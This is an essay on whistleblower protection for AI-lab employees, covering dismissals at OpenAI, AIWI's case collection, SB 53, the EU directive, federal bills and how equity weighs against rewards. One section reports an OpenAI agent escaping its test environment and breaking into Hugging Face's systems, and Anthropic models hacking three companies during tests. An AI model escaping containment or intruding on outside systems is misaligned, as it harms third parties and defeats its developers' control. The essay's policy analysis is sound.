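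Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition, according to the researchers' letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, so signing it probably doesn't explain the dismissals by itself. But the three dismissed researchers were unusually active, and two of them had helped investigate an incident that embarrassed the company. Without OpenAI's findings, nobody outside the company can tell whether it punished a breach of policy, criticism, or both. For now, labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

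OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside assessors and readable reasoning, and that it was finalising contracts with assessors. But Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Employees decide whether to speak up based on the retaliation they expect, and an unexplained dismissal can raise that expectation even if the company had a good reason for it.

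Clearer rules about contact with outsiders would help, but they may still keep staff from discussing the most important subjects. Anthropic agreed to give METR researchers employee-level access, but under the agreement staff are not supposed to share model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An Anthropic employee with Balesni's worry could describe it to METR only in general terms.

### Named and anonymous accounts

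AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. It used public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. Apart from Kokotajlo, the six named insiders worked at large technology companies. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned and campaigned against the project, which Google later ended.

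Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which then put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story. Shane Jones told US authorities that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some safety features.

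AIWI found that the insiders in all six cases tried internal channels first and that each case led to some change at the company. The second finding is much weaker than it sounds, because cases with no visible effect are less likely to be included in such a collection.

The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all reached the public through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request.

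Insiders who speak anonymously may later be identified. One of the anonymous reports, from February 2026, describes a special version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team used to compare leaked news stories with internal messages and documents. It helped the team work out which employees had access to the leaked information.

### What labs publish about their reporting channels

Internal policies could make some of these public disclosures unnecessary. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it.

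OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and says that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. According to AIWI, the ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees cannot enforce, and it is unclear how far the people who handle reports are independent of executives and of the legal and personnel departments.

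The Future of Life Institute also scored companies on whether they say publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. AIWI gives these results:

| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

These scores measure what companies have published, not how many reports a company received, how many it acted on, or what happened to the people who made them. OpenAI had the most complete public policy when it dismissed the three researchers, but that policy did not settle whether their contacts with outsiders were acceptable.

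### Would a reward or a penalty for silence have mattered?

The insiders who gave their names have explained their decisions in varying detail, so some of these judgements are tentative:

| Case | Reward | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Unlikely to matter, since he was ready to lose almost $2 million to stay free to speak | Unlikely to matter, since he had no specific violation in mind |
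| SEC complaint | Unknown, since the complainants' motives are not public | Might have brought the complaint forward |
| Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister, Kim | Might have led to a tip, if an authority had seen a violation | Little effect, since they had already objected internally |
| Coxon | None, since he described no violation | None, for the same reason |
| Balesni, Korbak, Wang | None without a law against designs that hide reasoning | None without such a law |
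| Anonymous insiders | Might have sent some to an authority instead of a journalist | Might have done the same, if the law required a tip |

Even a successful tip may earn no reward. Krupski's reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles, according to AIWI. But the US vehicle safety programme pays rewards as a share of a fine, so a recall without a fine earns no reward.

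Incentives could have made more difference to people who never spoke. About 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements, and each had a document they could have sent to the SEC. If each had a 0.1% chance of sending it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would have been 39%. A reward that raised each person's chance to 1% would have raised the overall chance to 99%. For a hazard known to only three people, the same increase would raise the overall chance from 0.3% to 3%. SEC tips are confidential, so somebody may have reported the agreements before 2024 without the agency acting.

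A duty to report might also have helped these signatories justify breaking their promise of silence. In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, simply telling people to report raised reporting even without a penalty. A duty could have applied to the staff who saw OpenAI shorten its safety evaluations only if the law had defined rushed testing as reportable.

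## What current laws, bills and contracts offer AI lab employees

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union pays people for reporting that an AI model is dangerous, and neither fines ordinary lab employees for staying silent about it. Lawmakers have mostly offered protection, which lowers ρ (the chance of retaliation) and L (the uncompensated loss) in the inequality from the first section but leaves the expected reward and the penalty for silence at zero.

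| Text | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | What retaliation can cost the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected violation of any law or rule | A government agency, or someone in the firm with authority to act | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and up to $10,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the most serious risks | A catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the firm with authority to act | Court orders and legal fees, besides remedies under other laws |
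| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees and individual contractors | A suspected violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The firm, an authority and sometimes the public | Compensation and penalties that each country sets |
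| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a neglected danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal advanced AI | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or the firm | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

### California's two laws

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* therefore describes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their staff. The section covers all employees, whatever their job. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation, so they are still protected if they make a reasonable mistake.

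The California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) strengthened the section by directing the $10,000 penalty to the employee who suffered the retaliation. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, the law also presumes that the employee's claim is right until the employer rebuts it. This presumption would help employees in disputes like those at OpenAI, which gave other reasons for dismissing people who had raised concerns. The penalty is trivial for a lab with revenue of $5 billion a year, which earns $10,000 in about a minute.

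Section 1102.5 has two large gaps for AI staff. It does not protect reports of hazards that don't violate any law. It also does not apply to employers' trade-secret rules or to action against employees who break them, which matters because much of what lab insiders know is a trade secret.

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly fills the first gap. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

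- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

These routes don't cover reports of some serious dangers. Writing about an earlier version of the bill, LawAI described a hypothetical model that gives terrorists excellent instructions for making conventional explosives. That danger would still fall outside the final law's definition of catastrophic risk.

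SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI, the bill as first introduced would also have protected contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A lab could narrow it further by giving formal responsibility for these risks to a small team.

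Other employees can benefit from SB 53 indirectly. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A lab that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks the law, so any employee can report the lapse under section 1102.5. But this gives labs a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

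A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of these duties, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. This penalty would not deter the firm in the earlier example, which gained $50 million by skipping a test, even if the firm were certain to pay the maximum for that violation. The penalty does not apply to retaliation.

SB 53 also helps covered employees fight retaliation. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the rules, a court must issue a temporary order that stays in force during an appeal, so an employee could get their job back long before a trial ends.

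Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the tips from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These summaries could be the first official evidence of whether lab staff use the law.

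### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law 740, lets employees report any activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. LawAI notes that Illinois uses a similar standard. New York employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

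In the EU, failing to control a hazard can itself be a violation. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with annual turnover of $5 billion, the maximum is about $150 million. On the same day, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

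The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. For the tool's first nine months, users could not count on protection under the EU Whistleblower Directive unless their report also involved a breach of another EU law that the directive covered.

The directive requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, according to Ganz and Koch. These deadlines address the fear that nobody will act. The directive also overrides confidentiality agreements when a person reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach.

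An engineer in San Francisco can send a tip to the EU's AI Office but may not be protected by any European country's law implementing the directive. SB 53 would not help much either, because its list of recipients for protected reports includes no foreign authorities.

### Bills in Congress

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would create the first federal protection specifically for AI workers. It would protect workers who report a lab's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before reporting.

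The bill would make retaliation much more expensive. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, 44–57% of it in equity. If a case took two years, double back pay would come to about $2.2 million with equity, or $1–1.2 million without it. The bill does not mention equity, but Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover it.

Employees would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and could go to court if it had not decided the case within 180 days. That is a long time to go without a salary, though many lawsuits take much longer.

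The bill had not passed by early December 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

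Negotiators had not released the final defence bill by 4 December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had agreed to include three bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. None of the three is a whistleblower bill, so it was still unclear whether the final bill would include the Grassley–Coons amendment. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

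The Great American AI Act contained whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it as a draft in June 2026 and later split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which in September still needed a committee hearing.

For employees, the draft's effect on state law could matter as much as its whistleblower clause. It would place a three-year block on state laws about how developers build AI models, and it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. California employees could report breaches of the new rules under Section 1102.5, which also covers violations of federal law, but they might lose SB 53's protection for reporting hazards that break no law.

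Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The White House has instead worked on voluntary safety and security standards for new models. In July 2026 it was discussing them with the frontier labs and had shared a draft, according to press reports summarised in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No draft was public by the end of that month. If such standards led labs to hire outside auditors, employees could report concerns to those auditors. But neither California law lists a private outside auditor as a protected recipient, and an employee probably could not sue a lab for breaking a voluntary promise.

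### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

The reward proposals closest to AI safety cover other kinds of violations. California's AB 2021 proposed rewards for tips about privacy violations. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay for tips about export control violations, especially the smuggling of advanced AI chips to countries hostile to the United States.

The chip bill largely copies the SEC's programme, but without its $1 million minimum. A whistleblower could receive 10–30% of the fine the government collects. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and would then have to update the whistleblower every 90 days. People could report anonymously and would not have to be US citizens. Those who report together would share the reward equally, so colleagues would have less reason to try to report first.

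The rewards could be large. Lawfare notes that several smuggling cases reported in 2024 each involved shipments worth more than $100 million. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20–60 million, or 10–30% of the fine. The same percentages of SB 53's $1 million maximum fine would be $100,000–300,000.

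The U.S. Senate passed an amended version of the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* on 20 May 2026. In June, Representative Kean of New Jersey proposed adding the text to the House's defence bill (U.S. House, 2026). The act was not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported as heading into the final package.

Most people who could claim the reward would work for chip makers, cloud companies or shipping firms. But the reward would apply to export controls in general, and the government briefly imposed such controls on two of Anthropic's models in 2026. If it did so again, a lab employee who reported an illegal transfer of a model could probably qualify, though reporting that the model was unsafe would not count.

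### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

A non-disclosure agreement can stop an employee from giving a lab's training methods to a competitor, and can usually stop them from giving confidential test results to a journalist. Whether it can stop them from reporting to the government depends on who receives the report and whether the employee suspects a violation.

| What an employee in California wants to do | Can the agreement forbid it? |
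|---|---|
| Tell the SEC about a possible securities violation | No |
| Tell a government agency in confidence about another suspected crime | Generally no, though trade secrets complicate matters |
| Tell the attorney general about a lawful catastrophic risk | Not if SB 53 covers the employee |
| Tell an agency about a smaller lawful hazard | Often yes |
| Give a journalist or an outside researcher confidential test results | Usually yes |

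The first row is based on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through the wording of its contracts alone, and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on this point. The rule does not protect a letter to California's attorney general or to the AI Office.

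An employee who discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to employees who disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official, and do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

These conditions exclude tips to the AI Office, whose staff are not American officials, and warnings about lawful hazards, which involve no suspected violation. The immunity also covers only liability under trade-secret law, so a lab could still dismiss the employee or sue for breach of contract. LawAI points out that courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee cannot count on that.

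SB 53 leaves unclear whether employees can disclose trade secrets when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks and, unlike section 1102.5, has no exception for trade secrets. But the federal immunity may not cover such a report. An employee could describe the danger without the technical details, but the attorney general might need those details to check it.

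The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has a similar weakness. No contract could waive its protections, but it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and adds no immunity for disclosing trade secrets. A lab could argue that an employee who revealed a trade secret while reporting a hazard that broke no law had acted unlawfully. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the 2016 trade secret immunity to reports of substantial and specific danger.

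Arbitration clauses move an employee's retaliation claim from a public court to a private arbitrator, but they do not stop anyone from sending a tip. Federal law generally makes such clauses enforceable, and California cannot easily override that law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let employees take these claims to court despite the clause. Public hearings would let colleagues learn how a lab had treated someone who reported, though some whistleblowers may prefer privacy.

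### When a hazard is also a securities violation

An employee at a private lab can also use the securities laws, because rules against fraud apply whenever a company sells shares, including to venture funds or its own staff. If a lab told investors that an unreleased model had passed a security test it had failed, an employee could report the statement to the SEC and might earn a reward. Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards.

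Staff at listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet and, since November 2026, Anthropic, have more options. These companies must publish regular reports about their business and its risks, which creates more statements that could be false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud internally, and companies cannot force their retaliation claims into arbitration. The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay at both private and listed companies, but only to people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation.

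Neither law helps if the lab tells investors the truth about a danger. If a prospectus warns that the company's models might cause catastrophic harm, it is harder to claim that the company misled investors about that harm.

### Visa holders, contractors and safety staff

Many lab employees are not US citizens and can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Back pay that arrives years later does not restore the right to stay. Ganz and Koch propose letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place. A temporary court order under SB 53 could also help if it restored the job before the worker had to leave.

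New York's law covers individual contractors, and the federal bill would too, but SB 53 covers only employees. A company that tests models for a lab may also fear losing the contract if one of its staff complains, and rules written for individual workers do little about that. Ganz and Koch therefore want to extend protection to outside evaluators and their employees.

Because finding faults is part of a safety researcher's job, an employer in some states can argue that a researcher who reported a failed test was doing routine work, not whistleblowing. California's Section 1102.5 rules out this argument by protecting disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties".

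### One warning under each text

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a practical test of these laws, bills and contracts. According to Lau and colleagues, an OpenAI agent under evaluation used two OpenAI models, one an unreleased prototype, to escape its test environment and break into outside systems. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

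Suppose that a week before such a test, an employee at a similar lab notices that the agent could reach the internet and warns that it might break into another company.

| Text | Would it protect the warning? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Only if the employee reasonably suspects a violation | Nobody has broken into anything yet, and the lab does not intend to |
| SB 53 | Possibly, for an evaluator | Whether the attack could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage |
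| New York Labor Law 740 | Possibly, for someone working in New York | Whether an attack on a software company endangers public health or safety |
| EU directive | Doubtful | The AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if Congress passes it | Whether a lab has "failed" to respond before anyone has warned it |

The employee's best argument in California may come from the lab's safety framework. If the lab promised in it to isolate models during hacking tests, the open connection could violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it. If the lab promised only "appropriate" security, the employee would have a much weaker case.

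The federal bill might not protect the first person to report a danger. It would protect reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, and that failure may not have happened yet when the first person speaks up. A court might read the bill broadly enough to cover that person, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The most direct step would be to warn Hugging Face, but none of the American texts protects an employee who does so. A tip to California's attorney general would be safer for the employee but might not prevent the attack, because SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for a penalty but not order a lab to stop a test. An internal report has the best chance of working within a week, but it would earn no reward. An employee who said nothing would face no penalty under these texts.

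### Arguments over broader protection

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has wide support among advocacy groups. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two of them wrote to the Senate committee responsible for the bill. It argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage reports to the government. Luskin emphasises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that workers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. LawAI adds that a new law could encourage reporting just by making people aware of their rights, including people whom existing law already covers.

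Trade secrets are the most serious reason to limit whistleblower protection. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the right employee. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These are good reasons not to protect every leak, but much weaker reasons not to protect a confidential tip. LawAI suggests that such tips go to a government office experienced in handling sensitive information, such as the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

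Broader protection could also attract weak complaints. An employee who expects to lose their job could file a report to gain California's 90-day presumption, much as less productive employees did in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues. Requiring a reasonable belief removes some of these reports. Ganz and Koch would judge that belief by what a person with similar expertise would think, so a security engineer would face a stricter test than someone in marketing. The chip bill would also let the Commerce Department bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible, and it would deny protection to anyone who knowingly lies.

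Some reformers consider the existing penalties for retaliation too small. Ganz and Koch want fines that rise with a company's revenue, and criminal penalties for the managers responsible. A federal law already makes it a crime to retaliate against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. Extending that law to warnings about hazards that are legal would be harder to justify, because a manager could face prison over a disagreement about how dangerous a model is.

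Employers may also object that staff could go to the government before the firm can fix the problem. New York addresses this by generally requiring staff to try to tell the employer first. The chip bill would require internal reporting only from certain senior, compliance and audit staff, who would generally have to report and then wait 120 days before claiming a reward. It makes exceptions for urgent financial harm and obstruction. That wait might be tolerable for a shipment that has already left the country, but an AI lab can plan, run and finish a dangerous test in far less time. A similar rule for labs would therefore need an exception for imminent danger, like New York's.

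## Whether a reward can outweigh an AI employee's equity

Equity can make reporting expensive in three ways. The firm may cancel shares the employee has already earned, or stop the employee from selling them. If it dismisses the employee, it keeps the shares that would have vested later. If the tip succeeds, a large fine or a delayed release may lower the price of the shares the employee still owns.

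Kokotajlo expected OpenAI to cancel his shares when he refused to sign its exit agreement. A company could also let a critic keep their shares but exclude them from sales, which is less visible. Staff at a private lab usually depend on the company to arrange a chance to sell, which Sayidali and colleagues consider a source of enormous leverage. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

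A law against retaliation can make the firm pay for cancelled shares and lost vesting, but not for a fall in the share price. Such a fall is not retaliation, because every shareholder loses the same percentage, including colleagues who stayed silent, so only a reward can make up for the loss.

### How much equity AI staff hold

Equity makes up roughly $245,000 to $317,000 (44–57%) of the $557,000 median yearly pay of Anthropic's engineers. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which proposes amendments to the bill of the same name, takes these figures from Levels.fyi. Employees enter their own pay on that website, so the figures depend on who chooses to post.

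Anthropic's accounts suggest that equity is at least as important as the website implies. The company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in one quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of it on stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. At that rate, it spends about $1.3 million a year on each of its 5,300 employees. This average overstates what a typical employee earns because it includes payroll taxes, benefits and the grants of the best-paid staff.

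A year's pay also leaves out the growth in value of older grants. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* valued all of the company's outstanding stock options and stock units at $232.5 billion, based on the $83 price at which Anthropic listed in November 2026. That averages nearly $44 million per employee, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Early employees probably hold much of this, so most employees have far less than the average.

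Even newer staff would lose a great deal if dismissed. The stock units alone were worth about $85 billion at $83 a share, or $16 million per employee, and their holders had not yet worked long enough to earn them. Most such awards require four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. More than four in five had therefore worked there for less than two years.

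### Whether stock options keep employees quiet

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. They studied 663 US firms that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011, and compared them with firms that faced no such allegation. Posner (2016) gives the main results, which measure the options granted to ordinary staff as a share of all the company's stock:

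| Firms and period | Options granted |
|---|---|
| Comparison firms | 1.62% |
| Misreporting firms, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting firms, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Misreporting firms, after discovery | 1.67% |
| During the violation, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the violation, where no employee did | 2.44% |

The last two averages are both below 2.49%, so they presumably come from a slightly different sample. Firms without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than firms with one, and their staff held more options in total, worth 6.14% of the company's stock compared with 3.47%.

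These figures are consistent with the idea that stock options keep employees silent, but other explanations are possible. Nearly two-thirds of the gap between misreporting firms and comparison firms existed before the violations began. Fast-growing companies may both grant more options and be more tempted to exaggerate their results. Outsiders may also have exposed the misreporting before employees needed to. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes later research suggesting that monitors look more closely at a firm's accounts when ordinary staff receive large equity grants.

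Call and colleagues described their evidence as circumstantial because they could not observe why employees stayed silent. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. The data end just as the SEC's reward programme began, so they cannot show whether a large reward would have changed the pattern.

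*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, an experiment by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, found no overall effect of options on people's stated willingness to report fraud. The researchers asked 211 people who had received options to imagine discovering accounting fraud at a company where options made up about 80% of a manager's yearly pay. Their average willingness to use an internal hotline was 5.69 on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate group of 216 employees, whose scenario did not involve options, averaged 5.85, and the difference was not statistically significant. But 57% of the second group had held options at some point, so the comparison does not fully separate people with experience of options from people without it.

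The terms of the options mattered more. Willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, when some options were already profitable and would vest the next day. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to stop the fraud before it damaged the company. Some may have had a different motive, since 65% of participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud. Most people asked knew that this would be insider trading.

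*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared shares that managers could sell freely with restricted shares, which they could not. Restricted shares made managers more likely to report when large rewards were available, but could make them less likely to report without such rewards. Most lab employees hold equity that they cannot sell freely, and no government offers them a reward for reporting a dangerous model.

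### The sanction needed to break even

Suppose an employee has $2 million of equity at risk, roughly what Kokotajlo expected to lose, and a 60% chance of losing it. A tip has a 20% chance of leading to a sanction, and the reward is 30% of that sanction. If everything else is left out, the decision inequality becomes:

0.2 × 0.3 × F > 0.6 × $2 million

The expected loss is $1.2 million, and each dollar of the sanction adds six cents to the expected reward. The sanction must therefore reach $20 million for the expected reward to match the loss. A 30% share of SB 53's $1 million maximum fine would be $300,000, which is less than the expected loss even if the tip were certain to succeed.

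The 60% figure is close to the overall retaliation rate among the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, but at most 30% of them lost their jobs unjustly. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were:

| Assumption | Favourable value | Sanction needed | Unfavourable value | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tip succeeds | 50% | $8 million | 1 in 230 | $920 million |
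| Equity at risk | $500,000 | $5 million | $16 million | $160 million |
| Chance of losing the equity | 25% | $8.3 million | 67% | $22 million |
| Reward share | 30% | $20 million | 10% | $60 million |

Doubling the chance of success halves the sanction needed for a reward to outweigh the equity at risk, and so does halving that equity. The chance of success matters most because it is so uncertain. The SEC's adjusted ratio of awards to tips in 2024, one in 230, is too pessimistic for a well-documented report, but the odds might not be much better with a regulator that has no AI experts. The size of the equity matters next most, and whether a law offers 10% or 30% of the sanction makes little difference by comparison.

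A fall in the share price can make reporting unprofitable even if protection is perfect. The employee receives the reward only if the tip succeeds, and in this example the price falls only in that case too. The chance of success therefore cancels out, and the reward has to satisfy:

reward share × sanction > percentage fall in the price × value of the shares kept

A $300,000 reward would cover a 15% fall in the share price for an employee with $2 million in shares, but less than a 2% fall for one with $16 million. A $1 million fine would hardly lower the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion, but a delay to its most important model might lower it noticeably.

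### Four ways to change the calculation

Lawmakers could raise the sanction, set a minimum reward, compensate employees for lost equity or help them pay for a lawsuit. Applied to the $2 million example, with invented success rates for the last two, these remedies have the following effects:

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fine for the hazard of up to 1% of revenue | A maximum of about $350 million for Anthropic, far above the $20 million needed |
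| Fixed minimum reward | Breaks even at $6 million, whatever the sanction |
| Compensation for 80% of the lost equity | Sanction needed falls from $20 million to $4 million |
| Legal funding that raises the chance of full compensation from 30% to 60% | Sanction needed falls from $14 million to $8 million |

The first row uses Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September 2026, which was $35 billion according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $20 million fine would be about 0.06% of that, so a sanction large enough to balance $2 million of equity could be small relative to the company's revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of a young lab's size. Anthropic's 2023 revenue was $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and 1% of that is only $410,000.

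Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, rather than for the reported hazard. Such a fine would make retaliation less likely, but the employee would receive none of it unless the law required that. Ganz and Koch would ideally have it paid to the person harmed. At a lab of Anthropic's size, the payment could be hundreds of millions of dollars, which might tempt an employee to provoke a dismissal. Lawmakers could avoid this by capping the employee's share.

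A minimum reward helps when fines are small, but a $6 million reward for exposing a violation that carries a $1 million fine would encourage staged reports. It might also make managers more secretive, as in the model described by the McCombs School of Business.

Compensating employees for lost equity addresses the loss more directly than a reward does. Employees currently can't be sure how much they would recover. Gitau and colleagues think a court would probably return vested shares and might count unvested ones, but they note that courts often treat such losses as speculative. In Shah v. Skillz, a California court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose that the bill's double back pay explicitly include equity, and Sayidali and colleagues would list canceling equity as a form of retaliation.

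Gitau and colleagues estimate that a remedy without equity would cover only 20–30% of the real harm. Their pay figures imply that it would cover 43–56% of a year's pay, so their estimate of the harm presumably includes growth in the value of the shares. That growth can be very large. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff and other holders sold shares through a company-arranged sale at $25.91 each, less than a third of the November listing price. An employee dismissed in April who received the April value of their unvested shares would have missed most of the gain.

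Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting as one solution, which would give dismissed whistleblowers their unvested shares early. They see this as a strong incentive, comparable to an SEC reward. It could also attract weak reports from people who expect to lose their jobs anyway.

Legal funding makes the other protections easier to use. AIWI offers defence grants and puts insiders in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free. A grant can keep someone from accepting a low settlement for lack of money, but it is unlikely to replace millions of dollars in shares.

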